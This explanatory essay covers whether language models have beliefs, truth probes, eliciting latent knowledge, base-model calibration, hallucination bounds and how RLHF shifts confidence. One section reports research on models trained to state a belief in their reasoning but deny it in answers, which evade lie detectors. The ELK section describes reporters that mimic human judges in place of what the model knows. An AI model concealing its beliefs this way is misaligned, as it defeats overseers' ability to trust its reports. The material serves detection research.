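Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They measured its log loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

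The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie doubts there will be a second world war and describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. These answers are poor forecasts rather than copies of false statements, since no one writing in 1930 could report on 2026. But a model can also copy mistakes that people made at the time. Most geologists in 1930 rejected continental drift, so a perfect predictor of their writing would usually reject it too.

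Text written after a model's cutoff date is hard to filter out completely. One version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws from his New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter model produces some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues attribute this to later text that their filter missed. A model can therefore give one answer that treats a war as unlikely and another that describes part of it.

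Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured such leaks more systematically. They trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on text from 1700 to 1913, then asked it and several similar models to explain and date historical events:

| Model after instruction tuning | Last year of training text | Events before the cutoff answered correctly | Events after the cutoff answered correctly |
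|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Under a looser standard that didn't require the right year, talkie showed some knowledge of 0.9% of later events and TypewriterLM of 0.6%. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to serials that the library had catalogued by the year they began. Low scores for later events are weak evidence of a clean cutoff when a model also fails on most earlier ones. Log loss is more informative. It rose for events around and after each model's cutoff, while a modern Llama model's loss stayed roughly level across the centuries.

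*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when judged by the probability they gave to the right answers, which is close to what log loss trains. Commercial models did better when the models had to write the answers themselves.

In these experiments, models tended to reproduce falsehoods when a rule, a widely shared belief, agreement among documents or the limits of a period's knowledge made them predictable. They tended not to reproduce scattered errors, largely because no single error was common enough to compete with the truth. A model won't necessarily reproduce a consistent error, though, as Krestnikov's one-entry table shows.

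## Whether a model's beliefs can differ from the probabilities it reports

A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 15% after "The capital of Australia is" is predicting how writers will continue the sentence. It could represent Canberra as the capital and still be correct to give "Sydney" 15%, because some writers are mistaken. The 15% therefore doesn't show that the model thinks Sydney has a 15% chance of being the capital, or that it has no view. The small networks of Joshi and colleagues came close to representing one answer while reporting another. When a network was about to give a false answer, researchers could read the true one from its internal activity.

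Philosophers disagree about whether to call such an internal state a belief, and researchers disagree about how to find one.

### Prediction and the aim of belief

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models learn only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs they have must be about statistical correlations between tokens. Goldstein and Levinstein reject this kind of inference from a model's training task to what it can represent. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) answers such inferences with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection favours reproductive success, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. Likewise, the fact that a model is trained to predict tokens doesn't settle whether it does so by tracking the truth.

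Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) make a different argument in *Are Language Models Rational?*, on which a pretrained model's internal states could represent the world accurately without being beliefs. They hold that a belief differs from other representations because its standard of correctness is truth. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake, but someone who falsely believes it has. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states only to improve its predictions of text. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the text best, a state containing that picture would be correct by the standard of pretraining.

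Hofweber and colleagues conclude that pretrained models "do not generally have beliefs", but that some other models "might well" have them. Fine-tuning can reward truthful answers, and a camera can make a model's states respond to what is in front of the camera. Developers could also choose training text because it is true. Training on text that merely happens to be true wouldn't be enough, because the argument concerns what the model's states are for.

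They also acknowledge a problem with their account of fine-tuning, which is that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. A rater who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward "Sydney". Their closing section still counts models trained with RLHF as fine-tuned for truthfulness, a claim that this concession doesn't support.

One reply is that selecting for prediction can also select for accuracy. A state that distinguishes Canberra from other Australian cities lowers the loss on atlases and news reports because the writers of those texts know the capital. Hofweber and colleagues accept that truth may be useful in this way, but they regard it as only a means to predicting text. That answer is hard to defend, because evolution also selected human memory and perception only as means to reproduction. If serving as a means disqualified a state from being a belief, people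 would have no beliefs either.

The reply is weaker where nearly all writers make the same mistake, because training then favours a state that represents the mistake. A pretrained model could therefore have some states selected for accuracy about capital cities and others selected only for accuracy about what people say.

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a claim $p$. It uses the model's probabilities for the replies to "Is it the case that $p$?":

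$$\text{credence}(p)=\frac{P(\text{assent})}{P(\text{assent})+P(\text{dissent})}.$$

Suppose a model is asked whether Canberra is Australia's capital, and it gives all forms of "yes" a total probability of 60%, all forms of "no" 15%, and evasions and other replies 25%. Its credence is then 0.60/0.75, or 80%. In a base model, however, the 80% is still a prediction of what share of writers who answer clearly would say yes, so it can't reveal a belief that differs from what writers would say. Hofweber and colleagues accept a related limit when they say their measure would fail for a model able to lie.

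### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model instead for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They set four conditions, which a state can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires the state to match the facts on questions where the model ought to know the answer. For example, the state should mark "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true and the same sentence about Sydney as false. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, coincide with truth on most test questions. If 80% of writers name Canberra, a state that tracks majority opinion also passes this test. Only a question that most people get wrong would distinguish it from a state that tracks the truth.

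Coherence requires the state to treat "Australia's capital is Canberra" as it treats the original sentence, and to treat "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" the opposite way. The state should also be consistent across combined claims, such as a sentence that names the capitals of both Australia and Canada. If the state comes in degrees, a strength of 0.9 for a claim requires 0.1 for its denial. Next-token probabilities don't meet these requirements across contexts. In the earlier example, a writer's mistake about Canada's capital lowers the probability that the best predictor gives "Canberra", but it shouldn't change a belief about Australia's capital.

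Current models fail some simple tests of coherence. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that models repeated their original answer to a negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" They argue that models handle negation by suppressing the original answer, not by using it to work out what to exclude, and that many of these failures occur because the suppression is too weak. So a model that says "Madrid" here may still represent Madrid as the capital.

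Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the state work across subjects. A method that worked for capital cities but needed retraining for chemical elements would help little with questions whose answers researchers don't already know. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a practical requirement, and they expect better methods to reveal uniformity that present ones don't.

The use condition requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. If researchers alter the state so that it marks Sydney as Australia's capital, the model should direct a visitor who wants to see the federal parliament to Sydney. This condition is hard to test because the right change in output depends on what the model is doing. The alteration should make "Sydney" more likely as the capital's name in an encyclopedia entry, but less likely in a list of common mistakes about the capital.

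Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested coherence and use from behaviour alone. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others requiring a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, a degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest.

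These predictions ranked the most capable models' responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best of these models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms.

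This is good evidence that capable models act on something like a degree of belief, at least in yes-or-no decisions. It doesn't show that those beliefs are accurate, because a model that consistently treated Sydney as the capital of Australia would be just as predictable. The inferred number could also represent what the model expects an expert to say. And it depends partly on the conversation. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came first.

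### Probes for truth

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. To train one, researchers run sentences they know to be true or false through the model and record the activity at one layer (one stage of its computation). Ravfogel and colleagues proposed that a model can come to separate true from false statements internally during pretraining if true statements tend to appear together.

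Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a probe designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell and applied it to Meta's LLaMA 30B. They tested it on topics left out of its training, then on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives its accuracy at layer 52 of 60:

| Topic | Plain sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after training on the plain versions and on negations from the other topic |
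|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81% | 37% | 60% |
| Companies | 74% | 43% | 60% |

About half the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The probe did worse than that until it was trained on other negations. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that it had probably learned a feature that accompanies truth in plain sentences but in few other kinds.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions that conclusion and suggests that success depends more on the model than on the probe. Its test is lenient, though, since it counts any result better than chance as successful generalization. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the layer matters too. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and scored each probe on a scale where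 1 means it ranks every true sentence above every false one, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal.

From layer 4 onwards, the probes scored almost 1 on new sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0. This would happen if they detected only whether a city and a country go together, because "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true although Paris and Australia don't match. Probes from the middle layers scored well on both kinds of sentence. A researcher who looked only at an early layer would have concluded, wrongly, that the model had no consistent marker of truth for these sentences.

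Even at the better layers, a probe trained on sentences about two cities scored only 0.57 on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained directly on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activity contained relevant information in a form the first probe couldn't detect. Probes for arithmetic also got worse as the number of operations grew. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a sentence changed the direction that the probes found, which counts against uniformity.

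Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and only probes that apply a linear formula to the activity at the last token, so a probe's failure doesn't show that the model lacks the information. A successful probe may have detected what the training text supports rather than a belief about the world, since almost every writer who mentions where Paris is says it is in France.

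Testing a probe on lies, where a model writes something it doesn't believe, does not fully solve this, because researchers must first establish what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note in *Did you lie?* that a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the reply as a reflex. Establishing the hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so the reasoning is partly circular.

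Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to state a belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One took its user to be a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it said it didn't know the user's gender. Three detectors that relied on internal activity or token probabilities were typically 81% to 85% accurate when researchers simply told the original models to lie. On the specially trained models, their accuracy fell to 50% to 65%, with 50% being chance. A detector that read the written reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

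### Eliciting latent knowledge

If a model holds information that its predictions don't show, one could train it to report that information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is difficult, using the example of a vault that protects a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, some of which are too complicated for people to follow. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the camera still shows what looks like a diamond. To predict that image correctly, the model may need to work out that a theft took place.

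The developers add a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on answers from people who have watched the video and seen the list of actions. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. A direct translator puts what the model has worked out into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the same video and actions. After the theft, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

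The simulator and the translator give identical answers wherever people are right, so their losses on those questions are the same. Where people are wrong, training favours the simulator. Suppose the labellers answer 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, the model has the correct answer to all 1,000, and each reporter gives its chosen answer a probability of 99%. The simulator matches every label and has an average loss of 0.01 nats. The translator contradicts 50 labels and has an average loss of 0.24 nats. Removing the 50 mistaken labels makes the losses equal, so training still doesn't favour the translator. The Australian problem is the same, with writers in place of labellers.

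Better labels help only up to a point. A trusted person could tamper with the camera and then correctly label footage that would fool an ordinary viewer. These labels would penalize a reporter that simulates the ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a cleverer viewer who checks for every trick a person might devise. The cleverer viewer would still miss a trick that depends on physics unknown to people.

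The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe the main ideas from 197 proposals for solving the problem. Several proposals relied on pairs of situations that look the same on camera, with the diamond present in one and stolen in the other. A simulator must give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ between them. But a reporter could also earn that reward by using the model's internal activity as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

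Another idea was to label each answer with how good its judge was, then ask for the answer that a better judge than any in the data would give. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly trains a language model on judgments of varying quality, then asks for those of an "ideal" evaluator when the model is in use. The Alignment Research Center had objected that, under the earlier proposals, a model might learn only how quality and answers go together in the data, and behave badly when asked for a quality that never occurred there. Scientist AI, a proposal from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, partly addresses this objection by separating the claim that something is true from the fact that someone wrote it.

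These objections show that a method could fail but don't show how often it would. To tell which of the two reporters they have trained, researchers need questions that the two would answer differently and whose answers can be checked without relying on the labellers. They could train a reporter only on questions that its labellers answer correctly, then ask it about a misconception the labellers share. If the labellers all think Sydney is Australia's capital and the reporter says "Canberra", it isn't simulating them, though it may still be simulating a geographer. A stricter test would use facts that nobody knew when training ended, but that the model could have worked out from its data and that someone measured later.

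A wrong answer on such a test could mean that the model lacked the information. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for cases in which a model correctly predicts the consequences of an event while reporting that the event didn't happen. In the vault, researchers could stage a theft and have the model predict what a jeweller will find when she examines the stone next week. If the model predicts glass while its reporter answers that the diamond never left, the reporter is not translating the information behind the model's prediction.

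## Calibration of models before post-training

Log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the text distribution, so a well-trained base model should be calibrated as a predictor of tokens. It is less obvious that the model should be calibrated about answers to questions, because one answer can be worded in many ways, each with its own probability. Researchers have nonetheless found base models that are well calibrated about answers, at least on questions where the answer is known.

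### Multiple-choice questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They avoided the problem of wording by labelling the possible answers with letters in the prompt, so the model only had to predict a token such as "B". Across a wide range of tests, the largest model's probabilities for the letters closely matched how often those letters were right. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

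Calibration also depended on the format of the question. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even 20 worked examples didn't help. The models may therefore have been comparing the listed options more than judging each one separately. But the largest model was also well calibrated when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, except that it was overconfident when nearly certain. It was worse at judging its own answers. Without worked examples, it usually gave both true and false ones about a 50% probability of being true.

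### Grouping answers by meaning

Most questions come without a list of options, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, let models answer freely and grouped the answers by meaning. If a model answers the question about Australia's capital 50 times and 35 of the answers name Canberra, whether as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or a longer sentence, its answer counts as Canberra with 70% confidence.

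In general, let $c(x)$ be the total probability that the model gives to all wordings in the largest group of answers to question $x$. The model is calibrated in this sense if, for every level $c$,

$$P(\text{the largest group is correct}\mid c(x)=c)=c.$$

Here, a group is "correct" if it contains the answer recorded in the dataset. This definition of calibration covers only the largest group, so a model could satisfy it and still divide the remaining probability badly among the other answers.

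### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

Nothing in pretraining mentions groups of answers, but log loss still penalises miscalibrated ones. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. On each of these questions, one could multiply the probability of every wording in the largest group by a factor $w$, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. If $c$ is the confidence and $a$ the accuracy, the expected log loss changes by

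$$\Delta L(w)=\ln(1-c+wc)-a\ln w.$$

The first term comes from the rescaling, and the second from the questions where the largest group is correct. At $w=1$ the slope is $c-a$, so reducing $w$ slightly lowers the loss if the model is overconfident, and raising it slightly lowers the loss if the model is underconfident. In the example, the best factor is 0.643, which reduces the 70% to 45%. After rescaling, the largest group has 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 60%, which matches the accuracy, and the loss falls by 0.023 nats per question. If confidence and accuracy agree, no factor lowers the loss, because $\Delta L$ is a convex function of $\ln w$ with its minimum at $w=1$.

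Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when its loss can't be lowered by any reweighting of this kind whose factor depends only on the model's confidence. The equivalence holds for any way of grouping answers, including by first letter. They also prove an approximate version, in which reweighting can lower the loss only slightly if the model is close to calibrated, and vice versa.

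The theorem doesn't show that real models meet either condition. To argue that they do, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes every improvement the model could easily learn. This is weaker than assuming that the model has reached the lowest possible loss, and they consider it plausible but not proved.

### Foreseeing one's own answer

Whether a reweighting is easy to learn depends on what the model can work out before it starts to answer. A model produces one token at a time, so it has to begin adjusting its confidence in Canberra at the first word. Suppose the overconfident model starts its answers in one of three ways:

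| First word | Original probability | Chance that the answer will name Canberra | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 40% | 100% | 0.643 | 34.3% |
| It's | 50% | 60% | 0.786 | 52.4% |
| Sydney | 10% | 0% | 1 | 13.3% |

The factor for each word is $1-g+wg$, where $g$ is the chance in the third column. The model can adjust "It's" correctly without information about which city is the capital, but it needs the share of its answers with that opening that go on to name Canberra (60%). It also needs its overall confidence (70%) from the start, because that determines $w$.

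Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with access to these chances needs only a small extra computation to do the reweighting. They conclude that a base model should be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. This prediction is easy for "What is the capital of France?" and hard for a problem that takes a page of working.

They tested the condition with five Qwen2.5 base models on school mathematics problems. For each model and each of three answer styles, they trained a small add-on to immediately give the final answer the model would have reached, right or wrong. The models were well calibrated where the add-on predicted their answers well. Calibration and the add-on's predictions were both worst for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers. The test covers 15 combinations of model and answer style,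 from one model family and one dataset, so it supports the explanation but doesn't settle it.

### Results for base models

The main experiment consisted of over 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Of the four datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, GSM8K contains school-level mathematics problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level ones. Each prompt included five examples showing whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 answers per question according to the model's probabilities, for up to 10,000 questions from each dataset. They grouped most of the mathematical answers by simple text matching and used another language model to group the rest.

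Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with under a billion parameters were, though they got far fewer questions right. Among base models answering directly, calibration error had no correlation with accuracy. That differs from the improvement with size that Kadavath and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions, but it fits the theory, which requires a model to foresee its own answers and not to have good ones. (The experiment also covered post-trained models, which were often miscalibrated.)

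Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. When a model worked through a school problem 50 times, its most common final answer was almost always right, but far fewer than all 50 attempts reached it. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning improved the answers, but the model could no longer predict at the start which answer it would reach.

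Log loss penalises this underconfidence. If the most common answer is always right and has 70% of the probability, moving the other 30% to it would save 0.36 nats per problem. But to make that shift from the first token, the model would have to compute the answer before writing out the working. The share of attempts that agree is then a poor measure of how likely the most common answer is to be right, as with the 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time.

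Calibration also deteriorates over long passages. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared base models' log loss on human text with their average log loss on text they had generated. A model that matched the distribution of human text would have the same loss on both. When the models continued Wikipedia articles or stories, the loss on their own text rose further above the loss on human text as the passage grew. Errors accumulated because each slightly odd token became part of the context for the next.

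Larger models were only slightly better. Cao and colleagues estimate that reducing the gap tenfold could require about ten billion times as much training data, at the rate of improvement they observed for text. They suggest rare tokens are the cause, since a model sometimes generates a token it has seen only once or twice and must then continue from an unfamiliar context. Good calibration on short answers therefore doesn't extend to whole essays.

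### What the models are calibrated to

Each of these question sets has an answer key, which is also the text the model has to predict. If TriviaQA's key gives Canberra as Australia's capital, "Canberra" is both the true answer and the next word of the document. A model that predicts what the key's author wrote would therefore get the same score as one that estimates what is true.

An invented comparison shows what it would take to separate them. Suppose both models have 70% confidence in their answers to ordinary questions, where writers agree with the facts. On a set of misconceptions, 70% of writers give the same false answer and 30% give the true one. One model predicts writers perfectly, and the other is certain of the truth:

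| Questions | Model | Confidence | Answers that are true | Answers that match the next writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Predicts writers | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Ordinary | Tracks truth | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Misconceptions | Predicts writers | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Misconceptions | Tracks truth | 100% | 100% | 30% |

Each model is calibrated to its own target on both kinds of question. Only questions about misconceptions distinguish the targets, and a few of them in a large test would hardly affect the result. If 10 of 1,000 questions were about misconceptions, the first model's errors on them would add at most 0.7 percentage points to its calibration error.

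The theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues applies to whatever answers the dataset records, true or not. If a dataset recorded the most common answers to questions about popular superstitions, a model whose loss could not be lowered by reweighting its answers would be calibrated to the superstitions. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge a related limit when they exempt TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Their argument requires the questions and answers to resemble the training text, and answers that correct what many people write may not resemble it. Miscalibration on TruthfulQA would therefore be consistent with their theory.

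Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA when their models could see lettered options. This doesn't settle whether base models track truth or what writers say, because a question with lettered options looks like an exam, and the people who write exam keys usually know about the misconception and mark it as wrong. A model that predicts writers well would therefore give the misconception a low probability. The result shows that the models could distinguish many misconceptions from the truth in this format, which is a useful ability, but log loss on exam papers would reward it too.

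A sharper test would use questions that writers get wrong in the same context the model sees, such as old exam papers whose answer keys contain known mistakes. A model that predicts the key would be confident in the wrong letter. Kadavath and colleagues describe their own target as "accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)", which does not separate what is true from what people say is true.

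### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

Calibration does not prevent a model from making things up, even if every document it learned from is true. Suppose a web page gives the birthday of a village postman whom the training data never mention. The model can do no better than give each date a probability of about 1/365, for a loss of 5.90 nats. If it moved half its probability to "a date I don't know", its loss on the actual date would rise to 6.59 nats. People who write "he was born on" nearly always know the date, so a model that predicts their writing well will name one. If it picks a date in proportion to its probabilities, it will be wrong 364 times in 365.

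*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) estimates how often this must happen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose a collection has 1,000 true statements of people's birthdays, of which 200 concern people whose birthday appears only once and 800 concern celebrities whose birthdays appear repeatedly. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that its fact no longer appears in the collection. By the same reasoning, the next statement someone writes has about a 20% chance of concerning a birthday the collection lacks. A calibrated model has to assign about that much probability to birthdays it hasn't seen, and almost all the specific dates it could give for them are false.

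Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, derive this from a more general result, which they had first published in 2025. It connects producing valid statements with recognising them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones, with $|V|$ and $|E|$ members. The text distribution $q$ contains only valid statements, and $p$ is the model's distribution. The model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if its probability exceeds $1/|E|$. Call the set of accepted statements $A$, and test the classifier on a mixture of half real text and half false statements drawn evenly from $E$. Its error rate $m$ satisfies

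$$2m=\frac{|E\cap A|}{|E|}+1-q(A).$$

The first term on the right counts false statements that the classifier accepts. Each of them has a model probability above $1/|E|$, so this term is at most the model's total probability for accepted falsehoods. The rest, $1-q(A)$, is the share of real text that it rejects. If $\delta$ is the difference between $p(A)$ and $q(A)$, this share is at most $\delta$ plus the model's total probability for rejected statements. Some of these are false, and the valid ones have at most $|V|/|E|$ between them. Adding everything up and rearranging gives a lower bound on how often the model produces a falsehood:

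$$p(E)\;\ge\;2m-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

No classifier can do better than chance on birthdays missing from the training data, so $2m$ is close to the share of birthdays that are missing. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small because each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones.

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues show that it is small after pretraining for the same reason that groups of answers are calibrated. If one multiplies the probability of every statement in $A$ by a common factor and rescales, the slope of the log loss at a factor of 1 is $p(A)-q(A)$. As long as $\delta$ is not zero, some small reweighting would lower the loss, and training tends to find it. Training that reduces $\delta$ therefore also pushes the model to produce falsehoods about missing facts.

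Kalai and colleagues calculate a minimum error rate for questions with random answers in a fixed format. If 20% of 100 million birthday statements are about people who appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model will almost certainly give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. The minimum is two points below 20% because of the ratio of valid to false answers and chance variation in the sample.

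The bound is also nearly the best possible. The proofs for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* construct a model that memorises every birthday it has seen and gives equal probability to all dates for the others. It outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as writers do in the training text. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is very close to 20%. With more admissions of ignorance in the training text, it would abstain more often but still answer at random in the remaining cases.

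### Which facts the bound covers

The argument applies to arbitrary facts, which nothing else in the training data helps to predict. Kalai and Vempala give the example of what one person had for lunch last Tuesday. If the person eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and will make fewer mistakes. They also find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent facts when the real ones appear many times in the training data. Capital cities do appear many times, so a base model that names Sydney as Australia's capital is probably reproducing writers' errors or has failed to learn what the text contains. Titles of academic papers also usually appear in several places, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references may come from a model's limited capacity.

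The original bound also needs an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over unseen facts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, the bound is vacuous once the number of training documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen claims per fact, which for birthdays is only a few hundred. The later version by Kalai and colleagues avoids this problem by treating each person's birthday as a separate question, but it assumes that the correct answers are independent and completely random.

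### Answering differently from how one predicts

These results apply to a model that generates statements in proportion to its probabilities, but models can be used in other ways. Kalai and Vempala distinguish prediction from generation. A phone keyboard is useful if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that writes whole sentences about who ate a tuna sandwich, and where, will mostly be making them up. Cao and colleagues describe how developers already depart from proportional sampling by routinely excluding unlikely tokens. They do this to keep long outputs coherent, although it raises log loss.

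Always choosing the most likely answer removes occasional errors such as "Sydney", but it doesn't help with the postman's birthday, because every date is equally likely and any choice is almost certainly wrong.

Abstaining does help, and calibration makes it possible to tell when to abstain. Among 50 sampled answers about an unseen birthday, the same date would almost never appear more than three times, while a well-known birthday would appear in nearly all of them. A program could answer only when at least half the samples agree. If 20% of the questions concern unseen birthdays, it would answer the other 80% correctly and say "I don't know" to the rest. The bound still holds because the program's output is no longer calibrated as a prediction of text. Writers give a date in the cases where the program says "I don't know", so $\delta$ is now 0.20, which cancels the 20% of errors that the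 bound would otherwise require.

Kalai and colleagues make the same point in general terms when they write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Their example is a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It would never produce a falsehood, but it would predict text very poorly. They also reject the idea that only larger models can avoid hallucinations, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

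When the signal of uncertainty is imperfect, abstaining withholds some correct answers as well as wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple form of abstention with four commercial assistants on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each assistant answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and the system abstained if they were not. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

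## What RLHF does to calibration

RLHF adjusts a base model's probabilities to increase reward, an objective that doesn't require them to match observed frequencies. In most measurements, models are overconfident after RLHF. It is harder to establish how much information they retain about their own uncertainty.

### From raters' choices to a reward

Log loss still has a part in RLHF, but the event it scores is now a rater's choice. Developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and fit a reward model to their choices. *β-DPO* (2024) describes the usual version, which relies on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If answers $A$ and $B$ have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted share of raters who prefer $A$ is

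$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The reward model predicts that raters will split evenly between two answers with equal rewards, and that 88% will choose $A$ if its reward is higher by 2. Log loss is lowest when these predictions match the raters' choices. If 88% of raters prefer an answer that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, the reward model with the lowest log loss gives that answer a reward 2 higher than the alternative's.

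Raters also respond to wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chat assistant. The model scored plain answers at 4.03, emphatically certain answers at 0.82 and hedged answers at −1.86. In the same research, people relied on plain answers 86% of the time and on hedged ones 10%. If the scores are treated as Bradley–Terry rewards, they imply that 99.7% of raters would choose a plain answer over a hedged one.

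### The optimum

In the next stage, developers train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting probabilities. The starting point is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, though the mathematics is the same for a base model. Let $p_0(y)$ be the starting probability of answer $y$, $p(y)$ the new one and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

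$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)},$$

where the second sum is the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the starting ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the solution by defining

$$p^*(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting turns the objective into

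$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The sum is another KL divergence, so the objective is highest when $p=p^*$. The optimal probability is therefore the starting probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\text{penalty strength})$, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a model starts with 70% on Canberra and 30% on Sydney, and the reward for Canberra is higher by twice the penalty strength. The new probability of Canberra is

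$$\frac{0.70\,e^{2}}{0.70\,e^{2}+0.30}=94.5\%.$$

The model has learned nothing new about Australia. If the favoured answer is right in 70% of such cases, the model is now overconfident by 24.5 percentage points, and its expected log loss has risen from 0.61 to 0.91 nats.

Bayes' rule would give the same adjustment for evidence that is 7.4 times as likely if the capital is Canberra as if it is Sydney. A reward could provide such evidence, for instance if raters had looked up the answer. But the size of the adjustment also depends on $\beta$, which doesn't measure how much raters know. With $\beta=0.1$, an advantage of 0.2 raises the probability of Canberra from 70% to 94.5%, and the reward model assigns that advantage when 55% of raters prefer that answer.

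The same formula applies to wording. With $\beta=1$, the OpenAssistant scores would multiply the odds of a plain answer over a hedged one by about 360. A model that had hedged half its answers would then hedge about 0.3% of them.

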